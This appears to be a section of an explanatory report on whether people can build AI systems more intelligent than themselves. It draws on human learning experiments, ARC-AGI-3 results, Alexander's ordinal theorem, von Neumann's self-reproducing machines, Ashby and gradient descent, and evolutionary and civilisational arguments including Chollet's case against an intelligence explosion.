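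A program that checks every route could find the longest one as easily as the shortest, but *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2006) found in two experiments that people were significantly worse at finding long routes than short ones. On long routes, people also did worse than the simple rule of going to the furthest unvisited point each time.

Chronicle and his co-authors consider the result consistent with an inherent ability specific to finding short routes. The result might also come from practice, since everyone spends years taking short routes and hardly anyone looks for long ones. The routes also differ in shape, because the shortest route on a flat map never crosses itself, so a good solution is a neat outline, while a long route is usually a tangle.

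Whatever the cause, people can learn the furthest-point rule in a minute and follow it with a ruler. They would then do as well as the rule does, so the experiment found a weakness in what people do by eye, not a task they can't learn.

Chollet's evidence that human intelligence is specialised includes the longest-route result and the claim that people can't handle four dimensions. Experiments suggest that the second claim is too strong. *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (Aflalo and Graziano, 2008) found that people who practised in a computer-generated maze with four spatial dimensions learned to follow a winding corridor to its end and point back accurately towards the start, which was out of sight. *Human Four-Dimensional Spatial Intuition in Virtual Reality* (Ambinder, Wang and colleagues, 2009) found that, with little exposure and no feedback, people could judge the lengths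 of line segments in four-dimensional space and the angles between them. Their judgements took the fourth dimension into account.

The experiments show that some spatial learning carries over to a kind of space that no human ancestor lived in. The skills are modest, though, and neither experiment suggests that people can picture a four-dimensional object as easily as a three-dimensional one.

### Practice, transfer and the g factor

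If people had a single all-purpose ability that training could strengthen, practicing one demanding task should improve their performance on unrelated ones. Psychologists call this far transfer and have looked for it in training in music, chess and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it).

Better studies tend to find less far transfer. *Cognitive and Academic Benefits of Music Training with Children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020) combined 54 studies with a total of 6,984 children. Music lessons appeared to improve other skills by about 0.2 standard deviations in studies that did not assign children at random and gave the comparison group no alternative activity. The effect was about zero once study quality was taken into account.

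Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working-memory training. People improved at tasks similar to those they had practised, but there was no convincing evidence of wider benefits when the comparison group had also done some training. Early studies of chess lessons were more encouraging, though few gave the comparison group another activity. A randomised trial in 100 English primary schools, led by John Jerrim, then found that chess lessons had no effect on mathematics results a year later.

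General schooling seems to do more. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) analysed data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds one to five IQ points. However, schooling covers many subjects, including some of the skills that IQ tests measure.

Without far transfer, people have to practice each new skill separately, but this doesn't limit how many kinds of skill they can learn. A person can learn chess, the violin and calculus by studying each on its own.

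Psychologists also use "general intelligence" to mean the g factor, which has little to do with how broadly a person can learn. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. The g factor summarises this pattern and typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a varied set of mental tests.

The g factor describes how test scores vary together across people, so halving everyone's scores on every test would leave it unchanged. A task that nobody can do doesn't affect g either, because everyone scores zero and there is no variation to correlate. Intelligence tests leave out such tasks anyway, as Chollet points out in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. We therefore can't use g to find out whether some tasks are beyond all humans.

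### Rerouted senses and the scrambled optic nerve

LeCun describes a thought experiment about something he thinks no human could learn. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and the normal wiring carries signals from neighbouring points in the image to neighbouring parts of the visual cortex, the brain area that processes sight. LeCun imagines cutting one optic nerve and inserting a device that reconnects the fibres in a fixed but random order. In an interview quoted by Yampolskiy, he says there is "no way in hell" that the person would learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy.

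The best-known evidence for a more flexible brain comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex. *Induction of Visual Orientation Modules in Auditory Cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) found that groups of cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, though their arrangement was less orderly.

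The ferrets could also use this pathway to see. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual Behaviour Mediated by Retinal Projections Directed to the Auditory Pathway*, trained them to respond differently to light and sound. When a light appeared where only the rerouted pathway could detect it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for light. They could also distinguish striped patterns, but the stripes had to be coarser than the normal pathway requires.

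Blind people can learn to use images converted into touch or sound. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a camera to 400 vibrating points on the back of a chair, and blind people learned to recognise objects from the pattern on their skin. A later system, The vOICe, scans an image from left to right and turns height into pitch and brightness into loudness. Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi (2012) found that trained adults who had been blind from birth could use it to score above the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness on a standard eye test.

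Neither line of research tests LeCun's claim, because his device would break up the order of the signals, and these experiments preserved it. Points that were neighbours in the image remained neighbours in the ferrets' auditory cortex and on the skin of the people in the chair. The vOICe converts position into time and pitch, but by a simple rule that keeps nearby points close together. The brains were therefore using a familiar kind of structure, though it arrived by an unfamiliar route.

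He is probably right about the scrambled nerve. Cells in the visual cortex connect mainly to nearby cells, so they would have trouble combining signals from neighbouring points if those signals arrived far apart. The ferrets saw less sharply than normal even with their signals in order.

But the scrambled signal would still contain the information needed to unscramble it. Nearby points in real images tend to have similar brightness, so two fibres that are often active together probably come from nearby points. *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues, 2007) used such regularities to recover the approximate layout of about a thousand scrambled pixels from about a thousand images. People could in principle build a device to put the fibres back in order, even if no human brain could learn to do so, just as they built chess programs that play better than they do.

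### People and AI systems on ARC-AGI-3

The tests so far were designed to explore human learning, while ARC-AGI-3 compares it directly with machine learning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Each game is played on a grid of coloured cells, and players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable pictures, but relied on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals.

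The designers also write that human reasoning, unlike that of AI models, is "*not* bound by domain knowledge". But Dubey's players slowed down most when they could no longer tell which things were objects. Games that depend on seeing objects can't show how people reason without knowledge of objects.

For the human baseline, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. When the foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that it kept a game only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, had completed every level on their first attempt. Most individual attempts failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, and 145 of those attempts (42 per cent) were complete solutions.

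The foundation revised or dropped games that people could not solve, so the test cannot show what kinds of problem people are unable to learn.

A player's score on each level is found by dividing a baseline number of actions by the number the player took, then squaring the result. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level. An AI system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 objects that this guarantees high human scores and penalises anything below them. The objection has some merit, since people who never completed a level don't affect its baseline.

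In March 2026 the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from three companies with scores above 97 per cent. The top scores depend heavily on how much of its earlier reasoning a model can keep. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only its own visible notes. A second setup uses features from the model's provider to preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The standard-setup scores below, except GPT-6 Astra's, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

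| Model | Month of result | Standard setup | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Poor memory can easily look like an inability to learn. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

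ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. On average it used about half as many. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even in games the systems solved.

People still cost less per game. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Smaller systems can also do well if their designers prepare them for the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open-source model. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access, and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The foundation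 warns that results from specially prepared systems partly measure their designers' intelligence.

Chalmers's condition is that people can build a system with more of some ability than they have themselves. These results show that people have now met the condition if the ability is learning a new game in few actions. The chess programs that beat Carlsen were better at a skill their makers had specified in advance, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns rules that nobody has told it. The ability is still narrow. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its next test, due in early 2027, will cover inventing new ideas, which is closer to what AI researchers do.

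### Training, tools and colleagues

AI research differs from all these experiments in who does the work and how long they have. Dubey's players spent minutes on a game they had never seen, and the ARC-AGI-3 testers had 90 minutes for about nine games, with no scratch pad and no way to run code. The AI systems could keep notes, and GPT-6 Astra devised an algebraic shorthand to record where objects were and what to do next. Nobody has measured how much better the human testers would have done if they could have taken notes or discussed the game with a colleague.

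An AI researcher has years of training and can write programs, run experiments and ask other people for help. These aids help most with the tasks that people find hardest to do by eye. A student who has the coordinates can calculate distances in a thousand dimensions as reliably as in three, and a short program can find a longer route than most people would draw. The experiments therefore probably underestimate what trained people can learn to do in their own field.

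These experiments may also overestimate how widely human intuition applies, because most of the tasks involve objects moving in space. A modern neural network has billions of adjustable numbers, and its designers cannot see what most of them do. In that respect, AI research is more like Dubey's game with the cues removed. Researchers can replace some of the missing cues with measurements and graphs, but they still have to work out what to measure.

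## Can a designer make something more intelligent than itself? Mathematical results

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known statement of the view that a machine cannot outdo its makers. In an 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, she wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that were true of every machine, people would need to know how to do everything a superintelligence would do before they could build one.

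A later saying holds, similarly, that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. A contributor to the mailing list Linguist List traced it to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited his father Emerson and dated it to about 1938. Anyone who thinks people must understand intelligence before they can build it could conclude that people will never build their equal, let alone their superior.

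### Minds and machines above a critical size

Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace that giving a machine its rules is different from knowing what the rules will lead to. He wrote that machines often surprised him because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. He thought people who denied this were making a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that a mind learns all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact.

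Turing also compared minds to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", because an idea presented to them produces less than one new idea on average. A few are "supercritical" and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether people could make a supercritical machine.

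If each idea leads to *k* further ideas on average, one idea produces 1 + *k* + *k*² + … ideas, counting itself. This sum is 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1, so the total is 10 if *k* is 0.9 and 100 if *k* is 0.99. The total has no limit once *k* reaches the critical point of 1. Turing had no way to measure *k*, and he described the comparison as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief", not as a convincing argument.

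The mathematician John von Neumann stated both the objection and a reply more precisely in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the other machine, as well as the machinery to read and carry out that description. It should then be more complicated than its product, and each generation should be simpler than the last. But living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods of evolution they have become more complex.

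Von Neumann resolved the conflict by designing a machine that reproduces itself. It floats among loose parts and has three components:

- The constructor builds any machine for which it has instructions.
- The copier duplicates the instructions.
- The controller starts the constructor and then the copier, puts the duplicate instructions inside the new machine, and releases it.

If the instructions describe the machine's own three components, it builds a copy of itself, which can do the same. The design isn't circular, because the components exist before anyone writes the instructions describing them.

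The constructor can build things larger and more complicated than itself, because the extra complexity comes from the instructions. The instructions can also describe an additional device, which the machine builds each time it reproduces. A random change to that part of the instructions passes to the machine's descendants without stopping them from reproducing. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complication can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so.

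Von Neumann had no measure of complication. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) introduces a measure of reproductive ability called "generation rank". It proves that descendants usually have a lower rank than their parents, but that there is a threshold rank, as von Neumann expected.

Von Neumann's design shows that a builder need not be more complicated than what it builds, but it doesn't explain where the instructions for a better machine would come from. In his scheme the instructions change at random, and most changes are fatal. People who want to build a superintelligence have to find good instructions some other way.

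### A measure of mathematical knowledge

Seventy years later, Samuel Alexander proved a theorem that supports the old intuition in one case. If a maker knows its creation's code and knows that the creation believes nothing false, the maker always scores higher than the creation on a certain measure of mathematical knowledge. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* gives the full theorem, and *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) gives a simpler version.

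The measure uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on to ω · 2 and far beyond. Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs that print other programs. He wanted a simple structure that resembled machines building machines that can build machines.

A program is a "notation" if everything it prints is a notation. Its ordinal is the smallest ordinal greater than those of everything it prints.

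| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | The program for 0 | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that prints "End", then keeps wrapping its last output in another "Print" | The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever | ω |
| A program that prints that loop | The program for ω | ω + 1 |
| A similar loop that starts from the program for ω | The programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on for ever | ω · 2 |

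"End" counts as a notation because it prints nothing, and so nothing that fails the test. A program that prints itself does not count, because its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

A person who keeps adding 1 to ω will never reach ω · 2. To reach it, they have to notice the pattern in ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and write a program that continues it. To reach ω², they have to notice that ω, ω · 2 and ω · 3 form a pattern too. Alexander conjectures that each of these jumps requires more intelligence than the one before. No agent can recognise every notation, because a program that printed exactly the notations would be a notation itself. It would therefore have to print itself, which no notation can do.

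An agent's score is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the notations it knows to be notations. An agent that recognised only the programs for 0, 1, 2 and the other whole numbers would score ω.

An agent "knows", in an idealised sense, whatever it would eventually state if someone ordered it to list facts forever, and it knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. An agent is "truthful" if everything it knows is true.

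### Why a knowing maker scores higher

Suppose that a truthful agent X makes a truthful agent Y, and that X knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful. Alexander's proof then takes five steps:

1. Imagine ordering Y to spend eternity listing notations. Since X knows Y's code, X can write a program P that prints the same list. X only has to paste Y's code into a simulator, and never has to run it.
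2. Since X knows that Y is truthful, X knows that everything on the list is a notation.
3. A program that prints only notations is a notation, so X knows that P is one.
4. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of everything on the list, which is also the definition of Y's score.
5. X's score is greater than the ordinal of every notation X knows, including P. It is therefore greater than Y's score.

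For example, suppose Y recognises only the notations for whole numbers, so that it scores ω. X combines all of those notations into one program, P, which prints them. P's ordinal is therefore ω, and X scores at least ω + 1.

The theorem also covers an agent that modifies itself, with the old version as X and the new one as Y. Choosing Y at random from several programs doesn't help either. If X knows that Y will be one of those programs, and that Y will be truthful whichever it is, then X scores higher than all of them.

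However, an agent can print an exact copy of itself, which has the same score. The theorem allows this because the agent cannot know that the copy is truthful. If the agent knew both its own code and that it was truthful, the proof would show that its score was greater than itself, which is impossible. The logician W. N. Reinhardt showed in 1985 that an idealised agent cannot know both.

So the theorem doesn't rule out X making a Y whose score equals or exceeds X's, but X then can't know both Y's code and that Y is truthful.

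### Why the chain must end

If each agent in a chain makes the next and knows its code and truthfulness, the scores fall at every step. No sequence of ordinals can fall forever, so the chain must end. A countdown from ω, for example, must first drop to some whole number. That number can be as large as we like, but if it is a million, at most a million steps remain. The theorem therefore shows that the number of generations is finite, but not what it is.

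There is no endless chain of these agents in which each knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. This conclusion holds even for someone who doesn't accept the score as a measure of intelligence, because the score isn't part of it.

Logicians have found similar limits for mathematical theories. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh (2018) studied theories about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. They proved that there is no endless sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves that the next one's theorems of a certain kind are true. These theorems belong to a broad class of statements about all sets of whole numbers.

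*Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) gives a short proof. It starts with a standard theory of this kind and adds the assumption that such a sequence exists. The enlarged theory can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so the assumption is false.

Pakhomov and Walsh also showed that, for most of these theories, rank in this ordering equals the theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, a usual measure of its strength. Alexander's score is similar to that measure, so it is a reasonable gauge of mathematical strength, whether or not it measures intelligence.

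An endless sequence is possible if each theory only has to prove that the next one is reliable on simpler statements, such as that a given program eventually stops. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) describes such a sequence of theories of arithmetic. The theories still do not get stronger, because each can prove that the next one is consistent, which the next one cannot prove about itself.

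### Two makers who keep secrets

Alexander suggests that two agents could get around the theorem by making a third together. Each writes part of the code and keeps it secret, and each trusts the other. Both can then trust the result, but neither knows all of its code, so neither can write the program P that the proof requires. The third agent might therefore score higher than either of them.

Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. By analogy, AI systems might need partners to keep producing successors, and he speculates that people could limit the process by building only one such system.

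The loophole depends more on secrecy than on teamwork. If the two makers shared everything they knew, they would amount to a single maker who knew the whole code. Their creation could score higher than either of them alone, but not higher than the two combined. Research teams normally share their code, so most would not benefit from the loophole.

Suppose one agent made both makers, and can work out from their code what they will build together and that it will be truthful. By the same reasoning as before, the system they build must score lower than the original agent, though it may outscore its two makers. Alexander leaves open how far the intelligence of later systems depends on which ones people build first.

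### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

In 2019 Alexander presented the theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He argued that a designer presumably knows the code of what it designs, and that a designer who wants an intelligent machine will make sure the machine doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods. He cited Kurt Gödel's remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures".

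AI developers have a trained neural network's code, which consists of a program and a very large file of numbers. But they do not know that the network is truthful, even if, like Alexander's designer, they want it to be. AI models sometimes make mathematical mistakes, and a model that believes even one falsehood is not truthful in Alexander's sense, so the theorem does not apply to it. Even if a model never made mistakes, its developers would have to know that it never would, however long it went on listing notations, and no finite number of tests can establish that.

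Machines can also learn things after their makers have finished with them. Alexander replies that, before comparing the two, we could tell the maker everything the machine had observed. The maker would then score higher than the machine, provided it still knew that the machine was truthful. But this doesn't show that the maker would have scored higher without the extra information, so a machine that learns from data its maker has never seen could still overtake it.

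The score also leaves out most of what makes a system useful. Alexander says that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for it, and grants that a creation may be better than its maker at solving problems, and so much faster that its maker could never simulate it in practice. An AI system with those advantages might be a much better AI researcher than the people who built it, despite its lower score.

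The idealised meaning of "know" assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know, which Turing called a fallacy. Under this assumption, anyone who accepts the standard axioms of mathematics already knows every theorem they imply. By that standard, an AI system that proves a famous open conjecture from the axioms has discovered nothing new.

Chalmers's condition for takeoff was that people can build a system with more of some ability *G* than they have. If *G* is Alexander's score, people can't meet this condition while knowing the system's code and knowing that the system is truthful. If *G* is skill at chess or at learning new games, the theorem doesn't apply, and people have already met the condition.

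### Building without understanding

Lovelace's objection and Pugh's saying both assume that builders must understand how their machine will do its job. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby explained why they don't need to in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956). He imagined a critic who says that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than its designer can.

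Ashby answered that medieval engineers could have used the same argument to claim that no machine could multiply a man's strength. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running, because the burning coal supplies most of the power. Similarly, a designer can make a small choice that sets off a much larger process of selection.

Ashby measured the effect in bits. Someone who decides which of two plumbers to call makes a one-bit choice. A secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a 15.6-bit choice, because 2 to the power 15.6 is about 50,000. Ashby had built a machine, the Homeostat, that tried random settings until its four needles came to rest at the centre. He had supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings but had not foreseen which ones would work.

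Such a search can be much faster if the designer can choose the best setting for each part separately. Ashby considered a problem with 1,000 parts, each of which has 100 possible settings. Trying all 10^2000 combinations would take far too long, but if each part can be set separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which takes a little over a day at one trial per second. A search is also much faster when small changes to a design have small effects, because the searcher can keep moving in the direction that improves the result.

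Gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, works in this way. For each adjustable number in the network, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error. It then moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times.

Suppose a tiny network has a single adjustable number, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. The training example has an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6. If *w* starts at 1, the network's answer is 2 and its squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error is then −16, so the error falls as *w* rises. If the training program subtracts a tenth of the slope from *w*, *w* rises to 2.6. The slope is now −3.2, so the next step takes *w* to 2.92. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, which gives the correct answer, although nobody gave the program that value.

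People can work out the answer in this example, but not in a network with billions of numbers. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, another page from the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI developers have made a lot of progress without understanding intelligence, as natural selection did before them.

Turing estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, could perhaps write an adult mind in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. He proposed building a simpler "child machine" and teaching it instead. He expected that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

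Lovelace's remark is still true of the training program, which follows exactly the instructions its programmers wrote. But the trained network can do things that nobody would know how to program directly.

Developers still need a way to tell good results from bad ones. Ashby's test was whether the needles had settled, but good AI research is much harder to measure. If the measure is poor, the system may get better at the wrong thing. Understanding how a system works also saves time. Turing expected experimenters to make faster progress than evolution because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

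### Self-reference as a threshold

Von Neumann's machine contains a complete description of itself, and a computer program can too. Pugh's saying may also appeal to people because such self-description seems impossible. A program that prints its own code, called a quine, stores a template of itself and prints the template with a copy of the template filled in.

The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem generalises this. For any procedure *f* that takes any program and returns a program, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. Programmers can use the theorem to write a program that does whatever they like with its own complete code, such as simulating it or changing it.

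In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Yuan and Zhang used this theorem to propose a new version of von Neumann's threshold. They describe a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, an ability they call "introspection", then evaluates the result and produces a modified version, which does the same. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it starts with this structure.

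They prove that some sequence of modifications can turn such a program into any other program. But in the proof, the program accepts every change and works through all possible strings of symbols, starting with the shortest. The result shows that the program can change any part of itself, but not that it could find an improvement in a reasonable time.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program that can make any change to its own code, and has no outside source for that code, must contain a complete description of itself. This follows almost directly from the requirement, because a program that changes one part and leaves the rest alone has to be able to reproduce the rest. But an AI system could read its code and its numbers from the developer's files. Zhang and colleagues would not call such a system autonomous, since it would depend on outside support. It could still contribute to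 an intelligence explosion, which doesn't require machines to work without files or computers that people provide.

A third result, which limits the evaluation step, is that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it performs above a given standard. The limit applies to any systematic method, whether people or machines carry it out, so in practice both have to rely on partial tests.

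The "Gödel machine", designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile, so it doesn't rely on tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical systems have given up on such proofs and use statistical estimates or benchmark scores. The developers of these systems therefore don't have the kind of certainty that Alexander's theorem assumes.

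Zhang and colleagues conclude that current language models show only "quasi-introspection". Models can partly predict their own behaviour and judge when they are likely to be wrong, but researchers disagree about whether they have special access to their own workings. In several studies, models that tried to correct their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds or got worse. One system, the Gödel Agent, can rewrite the code that surrounds its language model but not the model itself. Most of these studies date from 2023 to 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The paper presents the threshold as a conjecture and notes that its proofs do not guarantee that performance will rise.

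People don't have introspection in this sense either, since nobody can simulate their own brain. They have still built systems that outperform them at particular tasks, because designing a separate machine doesn't require a complete self-description. The machine in Good's argument could design its successor in the same way. Even if the conjecture is true, it would restrict machines that rewrite themselves in isolation, but it wouldn't prevent people from building a starting system or that system from building a better one.

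## What evolution and culture show about individual and collective ability

Evolution produced human minds without a designer, and Chalmers took this as a reason to expect that people can build such minds too. The strength of this reason depends on how lucky evolution was. It also depends on what evolution produced, since the ability to build things like computers may belong less to individuals than to their societies.

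### What follows from evolution's success

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two ways of arguing from evolution to machine intelligence. In the first, evolution's success is evidence that creating intelligence isn't extremely hard, so engineers will probably do it before long. But human evolution shows only that the problem has a solution, so the claim that people can find it needs its own support. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone with enough faith in engineers could leave evolution out, so Walsh's complaint about circular arguments applies here too.

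The second way is for engineers to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the animals alive at any one time have about 10^25 neurons between them. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would therefore take 10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^37 calculations per second. Their range is 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the simulation is. The fastest supercomputer of the time could do 10^16, and they estimated that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap.

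Engineers could produce intelligence with less work than evolution did, because evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of natural selection went into competition between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been fatal kept occurring. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such waste would cut the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

AI developers use gradient descent, which calculates what changes to make instead of trying them at random, and much of their training data is text that people have written. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether blind search would have been enough.

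### Luck that observers could not notice

Our own existence may tell us nothing about how easily human-level intelligence evolves. Whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who wonders about this lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

Philosophers disagree about that "may". Imagine that God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from everyone who exists. Your existence is then no evidence about the coin, but finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is evidence for whichever outcome creates more people, so tails starts out 100 times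 as likely as heads. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms then makes the two equally likely.

The second assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of about 10^1000. That would outweigh almost any evidence from biology, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will find this objectionable. Anyone who rejects the assumption has to look for evidence that we wouldn't be certain to see if human intelligence had evolved by luck.

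Octopuses, crows and elephants each evolved good memories and tool use independently of our own line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. People could have evolved on a planet without any of these clever animals, so their existence suggests that evolution doesn't need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal. No other living species has reached the human level, but the first to do so may well prevent others from following.

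The timing of our evolution is also informative. Physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that intelligence required a few "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the consequences with an example from economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Among the few people who succeed, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, because anyone who spent too long on one ran out of time.

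Hard steps should likewise be spread fairly evenly over the Earth's history, hundreds of millions of years apart, so it is very unlikely that two happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one did. The change from ape to human was therefore probably not a long series of improbable events, though it could still have involved a single very improbable one.

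Researchers disagree about whether there were any hard steps. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, used the dates of the major transitions to estimate that they would normally take longer than the Earth's lifetime, probably, and perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps and that each stage had to wait until the global environment was suitable, though they do not claim to have disproved the older model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the hard-steps model, arguing that it also gives the simplest explanation of why we see no sign of other civilisations.

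Much of this dispute matters little for AI. The usual candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Engineers with electricity and silicon don't have to repeat the first three, so their task is no harder even if those steps were extremely unlikely.

### Are people only just clever enough?

Bostrom says humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, which is one possible explanation of why they took so long to start one. He also denies, in the same sentence, that people are "in any sense optimally adapted" to the role (Goodreads, *Superintelligence Quotes*).

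The reasoning behind the remark is that intelligence rose gradually among our ancestors, so the first species intelligent enough to start a civilisation would do so before it had time to evolve much further. A commenter on the online post *How Smart Are Humans?* similarly argues that cleverer ancestors would have taken over the world sooner.

But people may have been intelligent enough to farm long before they did. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago, separately in several parts of the world. This suggests that people had lacked something else, such as a stable climate, a larger population or enough accumulated knowledge. If so, they could have been well above the minimum intelligence needed.

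Building a starting system is presumably harder than starting a civilisation, so if people were barely able to start a civilisation, there is no reason to assume they can build a starting system. Bostrom's suggestion is therefore a reason to expect that greater intelligence than ours is possible, but not that people are intelligent enough for the task, unless civilisation itself makes up the difference.

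### Chollet's argument that civilisation does the work

Chollet thinks that it does. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* drew a long response from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had been writing about self-improving AI since the 1990s. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes most of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

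1. A brain develops its abilities only in the right surroundings. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read.
2. If the quality of the brain were what mattered, people with extremely high IQs would have extreme power and would solve problems that nobody else could. They don't.
3. No individual can design an intelligence greater than their own. Billions of people can, over many generations, with the help of books, computers and mathematics. The resulting AI will be as unable as any individual to build its own superior.
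4. Civilisation already uses its knowledge to improve its problem-solving, and it has progressed at a steady pace. Physics did not advance more from 1950 to 2000 than from 1900 to 1950. Better brains would be one more tool in this process and would not change its pace.

If Chollet is right, people as a civilisation are intelligent enough to build superintelligence, but a machine somewhat more intelligent than one person is not, because it would lack the rest of civilisation.

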